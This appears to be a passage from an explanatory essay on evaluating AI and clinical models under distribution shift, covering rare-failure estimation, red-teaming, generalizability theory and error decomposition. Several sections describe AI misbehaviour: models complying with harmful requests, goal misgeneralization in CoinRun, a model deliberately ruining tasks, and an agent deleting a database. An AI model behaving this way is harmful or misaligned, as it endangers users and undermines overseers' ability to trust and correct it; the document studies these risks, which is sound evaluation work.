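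Several groups have tried to detect harmful shifts without labels. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes one such method, Detectron, which trains a second model to disagree with the deployed model on new cases. If the second model can disagree much more often on these cases than on cases from the original population, the method raises an alarm, because the deployed model's answers on the new cases have little support in the training data.

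Nguyen and colleagues adapted this idea. They briefly retrain part of a model to stay correct on a set of labeled development cases while changing its answers on the new ones. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the development cases, which keeps the error on the labeled cases high. If the new cases are different, the model can satisfy both aims, so an unusually low error on the labeled cases signals a shift. The method gave fewer false alarms about harmless shifts than competing methods. Its main results depend on a setting that the researchers chose using known shifted data, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Their proof that the method works applies only to very severe shifts, and the proof's condition failed on all ten datasets they checked. Because the method uses no labels from the place of use, it could not detect the clinic with the reversed database.

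The objection therefore shows that a single number for the size of a shift cannot replace a measurement of harm. These measures have a more modest and more useful role, which is to show evaluators where to collect labels. In the running example, the ages alone show that old patients will make up most of the clinic's cases and that the original test included only 100 of them. If the clinic checks the model's predictions for 200 of its own old patients and relies on the hospital's results for the young, it can estimate the overall error with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 from reweighting the original test. It will also learn whether the model's error for old patients is still 30%, and therefore whether their larger share of cases is enough to explain the extra errors.

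## The case for searching for rare and severe failures

The clinic could learn a lot by checking 200 old patients because the model was wrong about 30% of them. If a model instead gave a fatal recommendation for one patient in 10,000, a sample of 200 would have only a 2% chance of including such a case. The clinic would probably find nothing and might conclude that the model was safe.

Rare failures can do most of the harm. Suppose one kind of chatbot mistake costs $1 and occurs in one conversation out of 1,000, while another costs $1 million and occurs in one out of 10 million. On average, the first costs a tenth of a cent per conversation and the second costs ten cents. A representative test of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten cases of the first and almost certainly none of the second. Some evaluators therefore choose inputs on which the model is likely to fail badly, arguing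 that a safety test shouldn't be representative.

### What zero failures can prove

If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing them all. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed one type of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the formula, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,800, or about one in 930.

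In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit for OpenAI's own method, which has a new model answer recorded conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The table gives the chance that a failure appears at several failure rates, and shows what each rate would mean for a service with a billion conversations a day.

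| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1 million tests | Failures per day in use | Failure-free tests needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 100 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10 | 300 million |

If a developer sees no failures in a million conversations, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures a day. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator asks 1,000 questions ten times each and sees no failures, but failure depends mostly on the question, the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000 than to 3 in 10,000.

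A failure can be rare because few users send the prompt that causes it, or because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a common prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

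The grader was another language model, and its mistakes could inflate such figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if the model had never given one. But for a third model, Olmo 3 7B, the grader flagged an answer to only 17.9% of requests, so the grader's false alarms were probably much rarer than one in 10,000 and can't explain most of the result for Llama.

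### Worst groups and hard test sets

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. The model that did worse on old patients has a worst-group accuracy of 70% in both the hospital and the clinic. The measure doesn't depend on group size, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups the evaluator defines. A model that fails on every patient with a rare implant has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but only if the evaluator has made those patients a group. Defining many small groups causes a different problem, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below that group's true accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate for each of 20 groups, and the evaluator tests 50 people from each, the lowest score will typically be about 82%. The evaluator should therefore retest the worst group on new cases before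 reporting its score.

Evaluators can also build a hard test set without defining groups. They can collect inputs on which earlier models failed, ask experts to write difficult ones, or use a program to search for them. Finding failures in this way is often called red-teaming. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the model never fails in that way, and it gives the developers an example to work on.

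However, the failure rate on selected hard cases can differ greatly from the failure rate in ordinary use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, say that automated red-teaming shows where and how a model fails but not how probable those failures are. A model that fails on 30% of a hard test set might fail once in a thousand ordinary conversations or once in a billion. Hard test sets are also poor at forecasting whether ordinary failures will become more or less common. A search can find failures that no user will ever cause, and it can miss common ones if it tests the wrong inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a search that finds no failures cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour, because there are too many possible inputs.

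Eshra and colleagues try to estimate the probability of severe behaviour while searching for it. They define an artificial distribution of prompts and search it in stages. An evaluator might first find the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, generate more prompts within that tenth, and again keep the top tenth. If 30% of the prompts in the next round produce answers longer than the acceptable limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Evaluators can use this method to compare models on the same prompts, but users' prompts don't come from the artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in deployment.

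### Oversampling risky inputs

If evaluators know how common the risky cases are, they can test mostly risky cases and then correct for having done so. The correction uses the same weights that adjusted the hospital's test to the clinic's patients. Let P_use(x) be the probability of a case in use and P_test(x) its probability in the test, and let h(x) be 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. For a test of k cases,

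estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_use(x) / P_test(x)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is about a risky subject. The model fails on 1% of these requests and on no others, so its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A representative test of 10,000 requests would include about ten risky ones and probably no failures. If the evaluator makes half of the 10,000 requests risky, the test will produce about 50 failures. Because this test overrepresents risky requests, each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. A representative test would need about 5 million requests to produce 50 failures.

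The estimate is right on average as long as every case on which the model fails has some chance of being included in the test. A single estimate can still be far from the true rate if the evaluator oversamples the wrong kind of case. Suppose the model also fails on one in 50,000 ordinary requests, which raises the true rate to 3 in 100,000. There is about a 90% chance that the 5,000 ordinary requests in the test will include none of these failures, in which case the estimate will be a third of the true rate. If one appears, its weight of about 2 will make the estimate about seven times the true rate.

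*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied such methods to small language models and found that they beat random sampling. Angell and colleagues instead kept the requests unchanged and altered each model to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled 1,000 answers to each request and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The results generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 answers, and the researchers estimated that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

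They left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failures, so this comparison provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by direct sampling. They also found that, for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same request differently.

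Reichherzer and colleagues tested what happens when the oversampled failures differ from the real ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, which made insecure code too rare to measure without many samples. They then reversed the effect of the fine-tuning and kept going in the same direction until insecure code was common. From there they could estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate by reweighting the failures or extrapolating back. For example, if the model failed 10% of the time three steps away from the fine-tuned version, and the rate fell tenfold with each step back, the fine-tuned model would fail once in 10,000 times.

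For 37 of 41 failure rates, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. Each test needed about 1,000 graded answers, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. Reweighting worked about as well for short expressions, where the failure could take only one form. For longer programs, the altered model sometimes made different mistakes from the original. In one case the two models had no failing programs in common, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the counted rate. In another it was 11 times too high. Extrapolation also made errors, with one estimate only 12% of the counted rate, but it avoided the largest misses. These tests cover one fairly small model and short pieces of code.

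Williams and colleagues suggest adding this kind of oversampling to future deployment simulations. They note that it would still miss failures caused by a model's new ability if none of the old conversations called for that ability.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

An evaluator may be able to forecast failures without having seen any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that a given prompt will produce a given behaviour. A model may refuse a request every time an evaluator tries it and still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying. With this probability for each prompt, the evaluator can see how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

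For each probability p, Jones and colleagues calculate a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts. They let S be the share of prompts that score above ψ and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest 1% each produce the behaviour with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 0.1% with a probability of at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.25 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000. The evaluator would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although the worst prompt in the test did so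 only 0.1% of the time.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with up to 100,000 generated prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

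The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, or about 3,000-fold. The method is therefore often useful, but it sometimes fails badly, and the evaluator doesn't know in advance when it will. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out all the other ways of giving the same harmful information. Developers with access to the model's internals could use Angell and colleagues' weighted estimates to account for those other ways.

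Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, so they didn't test the method under a distribution shift. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail even without a shift. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

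They give two reasons why this can happen. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, and a kind of prompt that appears in deployment may be too rare to appear in the test. In their example, one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. If the prompts in the test have little in common with the ones that cause the failure, no calculation based on the test can forecast it. This may be why the method did better on Jones and colleagues' prompts, which a model had generated from similar instructions, than on the more varied requests of real users.

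Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a password-guarding game and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with traps. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against risk did. Both tasks were artificial, and the training prompts included the rare kind of failure that the later forecasts had to anticipate. Developers can't train this way for a kind of failure they have never seen.

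### Goals that match only in training

Some failures never occur under training conditions, however many cases an evaluator tests. A model may learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin lay by the wall at the far right, and the program learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the program still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the wall.

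Testing the program on a million new levels of the original kind would not have revealed this, because going to the wall would have had the same result as going to the coin in every level. The bound of 3/n would have been three in a million, and correct for those levels. An ordinary measure of skill would not have shown anything wrong either, since the program could still run and jump.

It is unclear whether the program had a goal at all, since it may just have learned to keep moving right. A level with the wall and the coin on the left would distinguish that explanation from a goal of reaching the wall. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it happens in language models, whose training is far more varied.

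Later researchers had similar programs ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Sophisticated detectors of unusual inputs did poorly, perhaps because a level with a moved coin looks much like any other. The simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking too long worked better.

An evaluator can look for such failures by listing the features that always occurred together in training, then testing the model on cases where they don't. This requires knowledge of the training data, and again it doesn't measure how often the failure will occur in use. Moving the coin shows that the program will miss it, but an evaluator can't weight that failure without knowing how often users will meet levels where the coin has moved.

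## Are differences between populations larger than variation within individuals?

The arguments for starting with the training population and for starting with repeated measurements depend on different guesses about which source of variation is larger. If results differ far more between populations than between measurements of the same person, an evaluator learns most by comparing populations. If repeated measurements vary far more, many apparent differences between populations will be due to chance. Researchers can measure both kinds of variation on the same scale, but which matters more also depends on how people use the results.

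### Splitting a measurement into its sources

A blood pressure reading can be written as a sum:

reading = overall mean + population + person + occasion + residual

Suppose the mean blood pressure over all populations is 130. The average in a patient's population is 4 points higher, and the patient's usual pressure is 11 points above that average. Today the patient's pressure is 6 points above usual, and the cuff reads 2 points low, so the reading is 130 + 4 + 11 + 6 − 2 = 149.

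Every term except the overall mean varies, and researchers call the variance of each term a *variance component*. If the terms are unrelated, the components add up to the total variance. In the earlier blood pressure example, people's usual pressures had a standard deviation of 15, and one person's readings had a standard deviation of 8. Suppose those people all belonged to one population, and the averages of different populations have a standard deviation of 4. The components are then 16 for population, 225 for person, and 64 for occasion and residual together. Variation within individuals makes up 21% of the total, differences between populations make up 5%, and differences between people in the same population make up the other 74%.

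To estimate the components, researchers need several populations, several people from each, several occasions per person, and at least two readings on some occasions. Repeated readings give the residual and occasion components, just as they gave analytical and biological variation for the blood tests. Researchers then estimate the person component by subtracting what those two components contribute from the variance of people's averages. They estimate the population component in the same way, from the variance of the populations' averages. Researchers who skip this last subtraction can mistake chance for a difference between populations. With ten people from each population and one reading per person, the populations' averages would have a variance of (225 + 64)/10 = 28.9 even if the populations were identical, which is more than the true population component of 16.

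The population component is usually the hardest to estimate, because studies include few populations. If a study measures the averages of three populations perfectly, and such averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation between populations still runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Recruiting more people from the same three populations wouldn't narrow this interval, but covering ten populations would narrow it to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

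The Milan blood tests that Campagner and colleagues used allow part of this comparison. For calcium, their figures imply that variation within individuals accounts for about a fifth of the variance between patients' readings. But all the patients came to one emergency department, so the data can't be used to estimate differences between populations. A direct comparison would require repeated blood tests of individual patients at each of several hospitals.

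### One reading or the average of 25

Now suppose that a device developed on one population reads 4 points too high for everyone in another, and that one person's readings have a standard deviation of 10. For the average of n readings from separate occasions,

expected squared error = 4² + 10²/n

| Readings averaged | Expected squared error | Share due to population bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 + 100 = 116 | 14% |
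| 6 | 16 + 17 = 33 | 49% |
| 25 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 80% |
| 100 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 94% |

A doctor who has taken one reading should take another, which lowers the expected squared error from 116 to 66. Correcting the bias would lower it only to 100. With the same device and patient, a doctor who already has 25 readings gains almost nothing from more of them, but correcting the bias would lower the error from 20 to 4.

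Averaging can lead to more wrong decisions if the bias remains. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a blood pressure above 140, and a patient's usual pressure is 137. With an unbiased device, a single reading exceeds 140 in 38% of cases and the average of 25 readings in only 7%. The biased device's readings scatter around 141, so a single reading exceeds 140 in 54% of cases and the average of 25 in 69%.

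The calculation also assumes that the 25 readings come from separate occasions. If 60 of the 100 points of variance come from differences between days and 40 from differences between readings on the same day, averaging 25 readings from one afternoon reduces only the 40. The expected squared error is then 16 + 60 + 40/25, or about 78.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends this calculation to measurements with many sources of variation. It is common in educational testing. A student's essay score is meant to measure how well the student writes, but it also depends on the topic and on who marked the essay. The researcher therefore decides what the score should describe (the student) and which conditions the result should hold across (other topics and markers).

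*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses this design to compare human markers with language models. It divides the variation in 30 students' scores on several tasks into seven parts: student, task, marker, each pair of these, and a remainder. The student–marker part, for example, is large if some markers are unusually harsh on particular students.

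A *generalizability study* estimates these parts. A *decision study* then uses these estimates to calculate how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of tasks or markers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) explains that, in tests of language models, a decision study can show whether an evaluator needs more runs, more models or both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends starting with a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in deployment.

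The usual summary is a coefficient between 0 and 1:

G = variance of what we want to know / (that variance + variance of the error)

What counts as error depends on the decision. If a device reads 4 points too high for everyone, a doctor can still rank patients correctly (a *relative* decision), but will treat too many of them if treatment depends on whether a reading exceeds a fixed threshold (an *absolute* decision).

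Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models score 1,946 transcripts of companies' earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts, 33.4% from some models generally giving higher scores than others, and 32.2% from differences between models that varied by transcript. For ranking transcripts with one model, these averages give a reliability coefficient of 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2) = 0.52. For absolute scores, the general differences between models also count as error, and the coefficient is 0.34. Averaging all seven models' scores raises the two coefficients to 0.88 and 0.79. In the study's own calculations for each measure, the seven-model average reached a standard of 0.80 on ten of the thirteen measures for rankings, but on only five for absolute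 scores.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five language models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of scaffold, the software through which a model carries out a task. The coefficient for ranking the models was 0.25, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. Even 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the estimated coefficient only to 0.51. The four benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about which of these models is safer in general.

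### A program that reads students' answers

In *A method to assess the trustworthiness of machine coding at scale*, Fussell, Stump and Holmes (2023) measured systematic and random error in the same experiment. They trained a simple program on physics students' answers to a survey question about what makes an experimental result trustworthy. The program decided whether each answer mentioned consistent results, such as repeated trials. The researchers compared the share of answers it flagged with the share a human coder flagged.

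Of the 500 training answers, 80% came from surveys after a physics course and 20% from surveys before it. The researchers tested the program on new answers with the same mix, then on answers from before the course only, which they treated as a new population. The systematic error depended on the share of answers the program flagged, E:

- same population: error = 0.175 − 0.329 × E
- new population: error = 0.273 − 0.494 × E

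When the program flagged 80% of the answers, its estimate was on average 8.8 points too low in the original population and 12.2 points too low in the new one. When it flagged about 55%, both errors were close to zero. The random error was the same in both populations, at √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, for a sample of 100 answers with 80% flagged. With 1,000 answers, the random error would fall to 1.3 points, but the bias in the new population would still be 12.2 points.

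The random error comes from which answers happen to be sampled. For a yes-or-no label, it depends only on the share flagged and the number of answers, so it could hardly have differed between the populations, and finding it unchanged is not very informative. The program also gives the same answer the same label every time, and the study has no repeated answers from one student under unchanged conditions. The study therefore compares population bias with sampling error rather than with variability within individuals. Some students may have answered both before and after the course, in which case part of the difference between "populations" is due to when they answered.

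The result was different for a second label, which marked mentions of measurement uncertainty. The program had learned from answers given before and after the course, and the new population contained only answers given after it. When the program flagged 40.9% of the answers, the estimated bias was 3.9 points in the original population and 1.4 points in the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. This change of population may have been milder than the first, but an evaluator who had tested only one label could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

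Fussell and colleagues also retrained the program on different answers, and its systematic error changed by more than sampling error would explain. Whether such an error counts as bias or variance depends on what the evaluator repeats. It is variance across many retrainings, but it is bias for a school that uses only one version of the program, because the error from that version's training never averages out.

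### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the request and ran each 100 times on each model. They counted the ideas and used a program to rate their originality.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
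|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Differences between prompts | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Models reacting differently to prompts | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of one model with one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

In this study, each model takes the place of a person. Variation within a model made up three times as large a share of the variance in the number of ideas as in their originality, although both measures came from the same answers. One possible reason is that each originality score was an average over about 48 ideas, while the number of ideas was a single count.

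A decision study uses these figures to compare evaluation designs. Suppose an evaluator can make ten runs per model and wants to rank the models by the number of ideas. Ten runs of one prompt give a coefficient of 51.3/(51.3 + 10.8 + 3.4) = 0.78. One run of each of ten prompts gives 51.3/(51.3 + 1.1 + 3.4) = 0.92, because this also averages out differences in how the models respond to each prompt.

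The percentages would change with other models and prompts. If the 10 prompts had been nearly identical, they would have explained almost none of the variation. The published intervals don't reflect this, because Haase and colleagues calculated them by resampling the runs while keeping the same 12 models and 10 prompts. The interval for the share of variation in originality explained by prompts is only 35.8% to 37.1%.

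### Graders who disagree with each other

Repeating a test with the same grader shows how consistent that grader is, but not how much the result would change with another grader. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured both for language models that grade other models' answers. GPT-4o mini graded 200 answers ten times on each of several criteria, and three different models graded the same answers once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation for one answer was 0.043 to 0.054 across repeated grades and 0.100 to 0.221 across graders.

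Disagreement between graders was therefore two to four times as large as one grader's disagreement with itself. This is a ratio of standard deviations, although Dalerci and colleagues describe it as a ratio of variances. The variances, which unlike standard deviations can be added together, differ by a factor of about 5 to 17. The within-grader figure comes from a single model at temperature 0, so other graders may be less consistent.

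Some of the disagreement arose because some graders scored more strictly than others. GPT-4o mini gave an average score of 0.823 for how faithful answers were to a source text, while Mistral-Large-3 gave 0.898. But the graders also ranked the answers differently, with average correlations between 0.43 and 0.68. Human graders often agree no better on such questions.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, apply generalizability theory to this problem. If a model answers n questions once each, and one grader picked at random from a panel of five grades them all, then

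variance of the score = (question + answer + residual)/n + grader

For GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of 80 conversations, the first three components add up to 1.27 and the grader component is 0.34. The choice of grader would account for 21% of the variance with a single question, but it accounts for about 96% with all 80. The grader's strictness has the same effect here as the population bias in the blood pressure example. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls adding more questions "futile" against this kind of error.

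Zhu and colleagues instead rotate the five graders through the 80 questions, so that each grades 16. The number of grades stays the same, but differences in the graders' average strictness cancel out. By their formula, the standard deviation of GPT-5.2's score falls from 0.60 to 0.13 on a ten-point scale.

Rotating graders can't remove an error they all share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons in US primary schools. The models agreed with each other more than with expert raters, and combining their ratings often worsened the match with pupils' learning gains. Hardy and Kim attribute much of the error to the models' common training. However, learning gains are a noisy measure of one lesson, and because every model is compared with the same gains, the noise makes their errors look more alike than they are. The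 models' closer agreement with each other than with experts is better evidence of a shared bias, because it doesn't depend on the learning gains.

### Are language models' failures mostly random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use bias and variance to ask how very capable models will fail. A model might consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, or it might act erratically and pursue no goal at all. The researchers keep the model fixed and usually ask each question at least 30 times, so bias and variance here describe its repeated answers, not retrained versions. They define

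error-incoherence = total variance / total error

with both totals taken over all the questions.

If a model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability p, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence, which is the share of the error due to variance, is p. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question has an error-incoherence of 60%. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of 0. The paper's main results use a different measure of distance, but squared error gave similar results.

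The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The clearest finding was that the random share of the error was larger on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a higher random share, although its accuracy was about the same.

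The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. The random share of their error fell with model size on easy questions but rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In an artificial task, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random.

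When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same, as with the blood pressure readings. They conclude that advanced AI may more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't show how large either part is. If a model has almost no bias and slightly more variance, nearly all of its error is random, but it may still be extremely good at pursuing a harmful goal. The two-answer example shows the same problem, because the random share of the error rises from 60% to 99.9% as the model becomes more accurate. RobertM also points out that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the paper's experiments, and that the small networks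 in the artificial task were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated answers. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". RobertM had also argued that AI companies are working hard to make models coherent over long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, answered that the companies are reducing total error without putting meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

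*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation with reasoning length but not the explanation. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The longer answers to a question would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The experiment that splits each question's answers by length can't rule this out.

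The measure also doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate acts. If a model ruins a task in 1% of runs, the two-answer formula counts 99% of its error as random, whether the model did so by mistake or in pursuit of a goal. The paper is good evidence that errors on long tasks are less repeatable, but weak evidence about whether future models will have harmful goals.

### What does not carry over from medicine

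The same arithmetic applies to patients and language models, but the two differ in several ways. A model's variation between runs depends partly on its temperature, a setting the developer chooses, whereas a doctor can't switch off the biological causes of variation in a person's blood pressure. An evaluator who finds that differences between user groups are twice as large as variation between runs may therefore get a different ratio if the settings change.

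One patient's good and bad days are largely independent of another's, so they tend to cancel out across a hospital. But millions of people may use the same language model, and any bias it has will recur in all of their conversations. Bias can therefore matter more for the total harm across many users than for a single patient with one reading.

Averaging is often impossible as well. A doctor can average 25 readings, and a program can take a vote among 25 answers to a multiple-choice question, but nobody can average 25 emails. Hägele and colleagues also point out that an AI system's actions in the world often can't be undone. If an agent runs once and deletes a database, it doesn't help that it would have left the database alone in 24 other runs. The first row of the blood pressure table applies here, because no averaging reduces the variance.

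In medicine, a "population" is a group of people, but in research on language models it may be a set of users, prompts or models. To find out whether a chatbot serves Brazilians worse than Canadians, an evaluator needs several users from each country, several requests from each user and several runs of each request. The users then correspond to the patients in a medical study, and the chatbot to the measuring device. Testing 12 models 100 times each on requests the researchers wrote themselves can't show this difference, however precise the results.

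## Did the inputs change, or their relation to the outcome?

When a model does worse in use than in development and chance doesn't explain the difference, its developers need to know the cause. If only the inputs changed (a covariate shift), the old data are still correct about each kind of case, but if the relation between inputs and outcome changed (a concept shift), the old data now contain wrong answers.

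Suppose a clinic sees many more old patients than the hospital that developed its model. If patients with the same recorded inputs have the same risk of disease in both places, the developers can retrain the model with more weight on the hospital's few old patients, or collect more records of such patients. But suppose that, among old patients with a certain blood result, 30% had the disease in the hospital and 60% have it in the clinic. Giving the hospital's old patients more weight would only move the model's estimate closer to 30%. The developers would need outcomes from the clinic's own patients, or a new variable that explains why the two groups differ.

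### Comparing errors on a shared population

Most drops in performance come from both a change in the inputs and a change in their relation to the outcome, so developers need to know how much each contributed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) notes that even advanced monitoring systems detect a drop without explaining it. Its method, DISDE, divides the drop into parts.

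To isolate a change in the relation, an evaluator has to compare the model's errors on the same kinds of cases in both places, which is possible only for cases that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a *shared population*, which consists mostly of cases that are common in both places. If p(x) is the share of a kind of case in development and q(x) its share in use, its share of the shared population is proportional to

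p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Take the two age groups again, with 90% young patients in the hospital and 40% in the clinic, but with new error rates. The model errs on 10% of young and 30% of old patients in the hospital, and on 12% and 40% in the clinic. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.4 / 1.3 = 0.277 for the young and 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.086 for the old. Scaled to add up to 100%, these are 76.4% and 23.6%. The evaluator then calculates four overall error rates:

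| Mix of patients | Error rates by age from | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Hospital | 0.120 |
| Shared population | Hospital | 0.147 |
| Shared population | Clinic | 0.186 |
| Clinic | Clinic | 0.288 |

Each step down the table changes either the mix of patients or the error rates, but not both. The three increases are the terms of the decomposition and add up to the full rise of 0.168.

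- *Harder familiar cases* add 0.027. The shared population contains more old patients than the hospital's, and the model already did worse on them there. Reweighting the hospital's data may help.
- *Changed relation* adds 0.039. The mix of ages stays the same, but the model makes more mistakes on patients of the same age. The developers probably need labels from the clinic or additional variables.
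- *Unfamiliar cases* add 0.102. The clinic has even more old patients than the shared population, and the hospital had few of them. The developers should collect data on such patients.

With dozens of inputs, nobody can list p(x) and q(x) for every kind of case. Cai and colleagues train a classifier on equal numbers of cases from development and use to estimate the probability that a case came from each. They weight each development case by the probability that it came from use, and each case from use by the probability that it came from development. A young hospital patient gets a weight of 0.4/1.3 = 0.31 and an old one 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. Among 1,000 hospital patients, the 900 young ones count as 277 and the 100 old ones as 86, which are the proportions of the shared population. Cases that clearly come from only one of the two places get almost no weight. No weight can exceed 1, whereas ordinary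 importance weighting counted each old patient six times.

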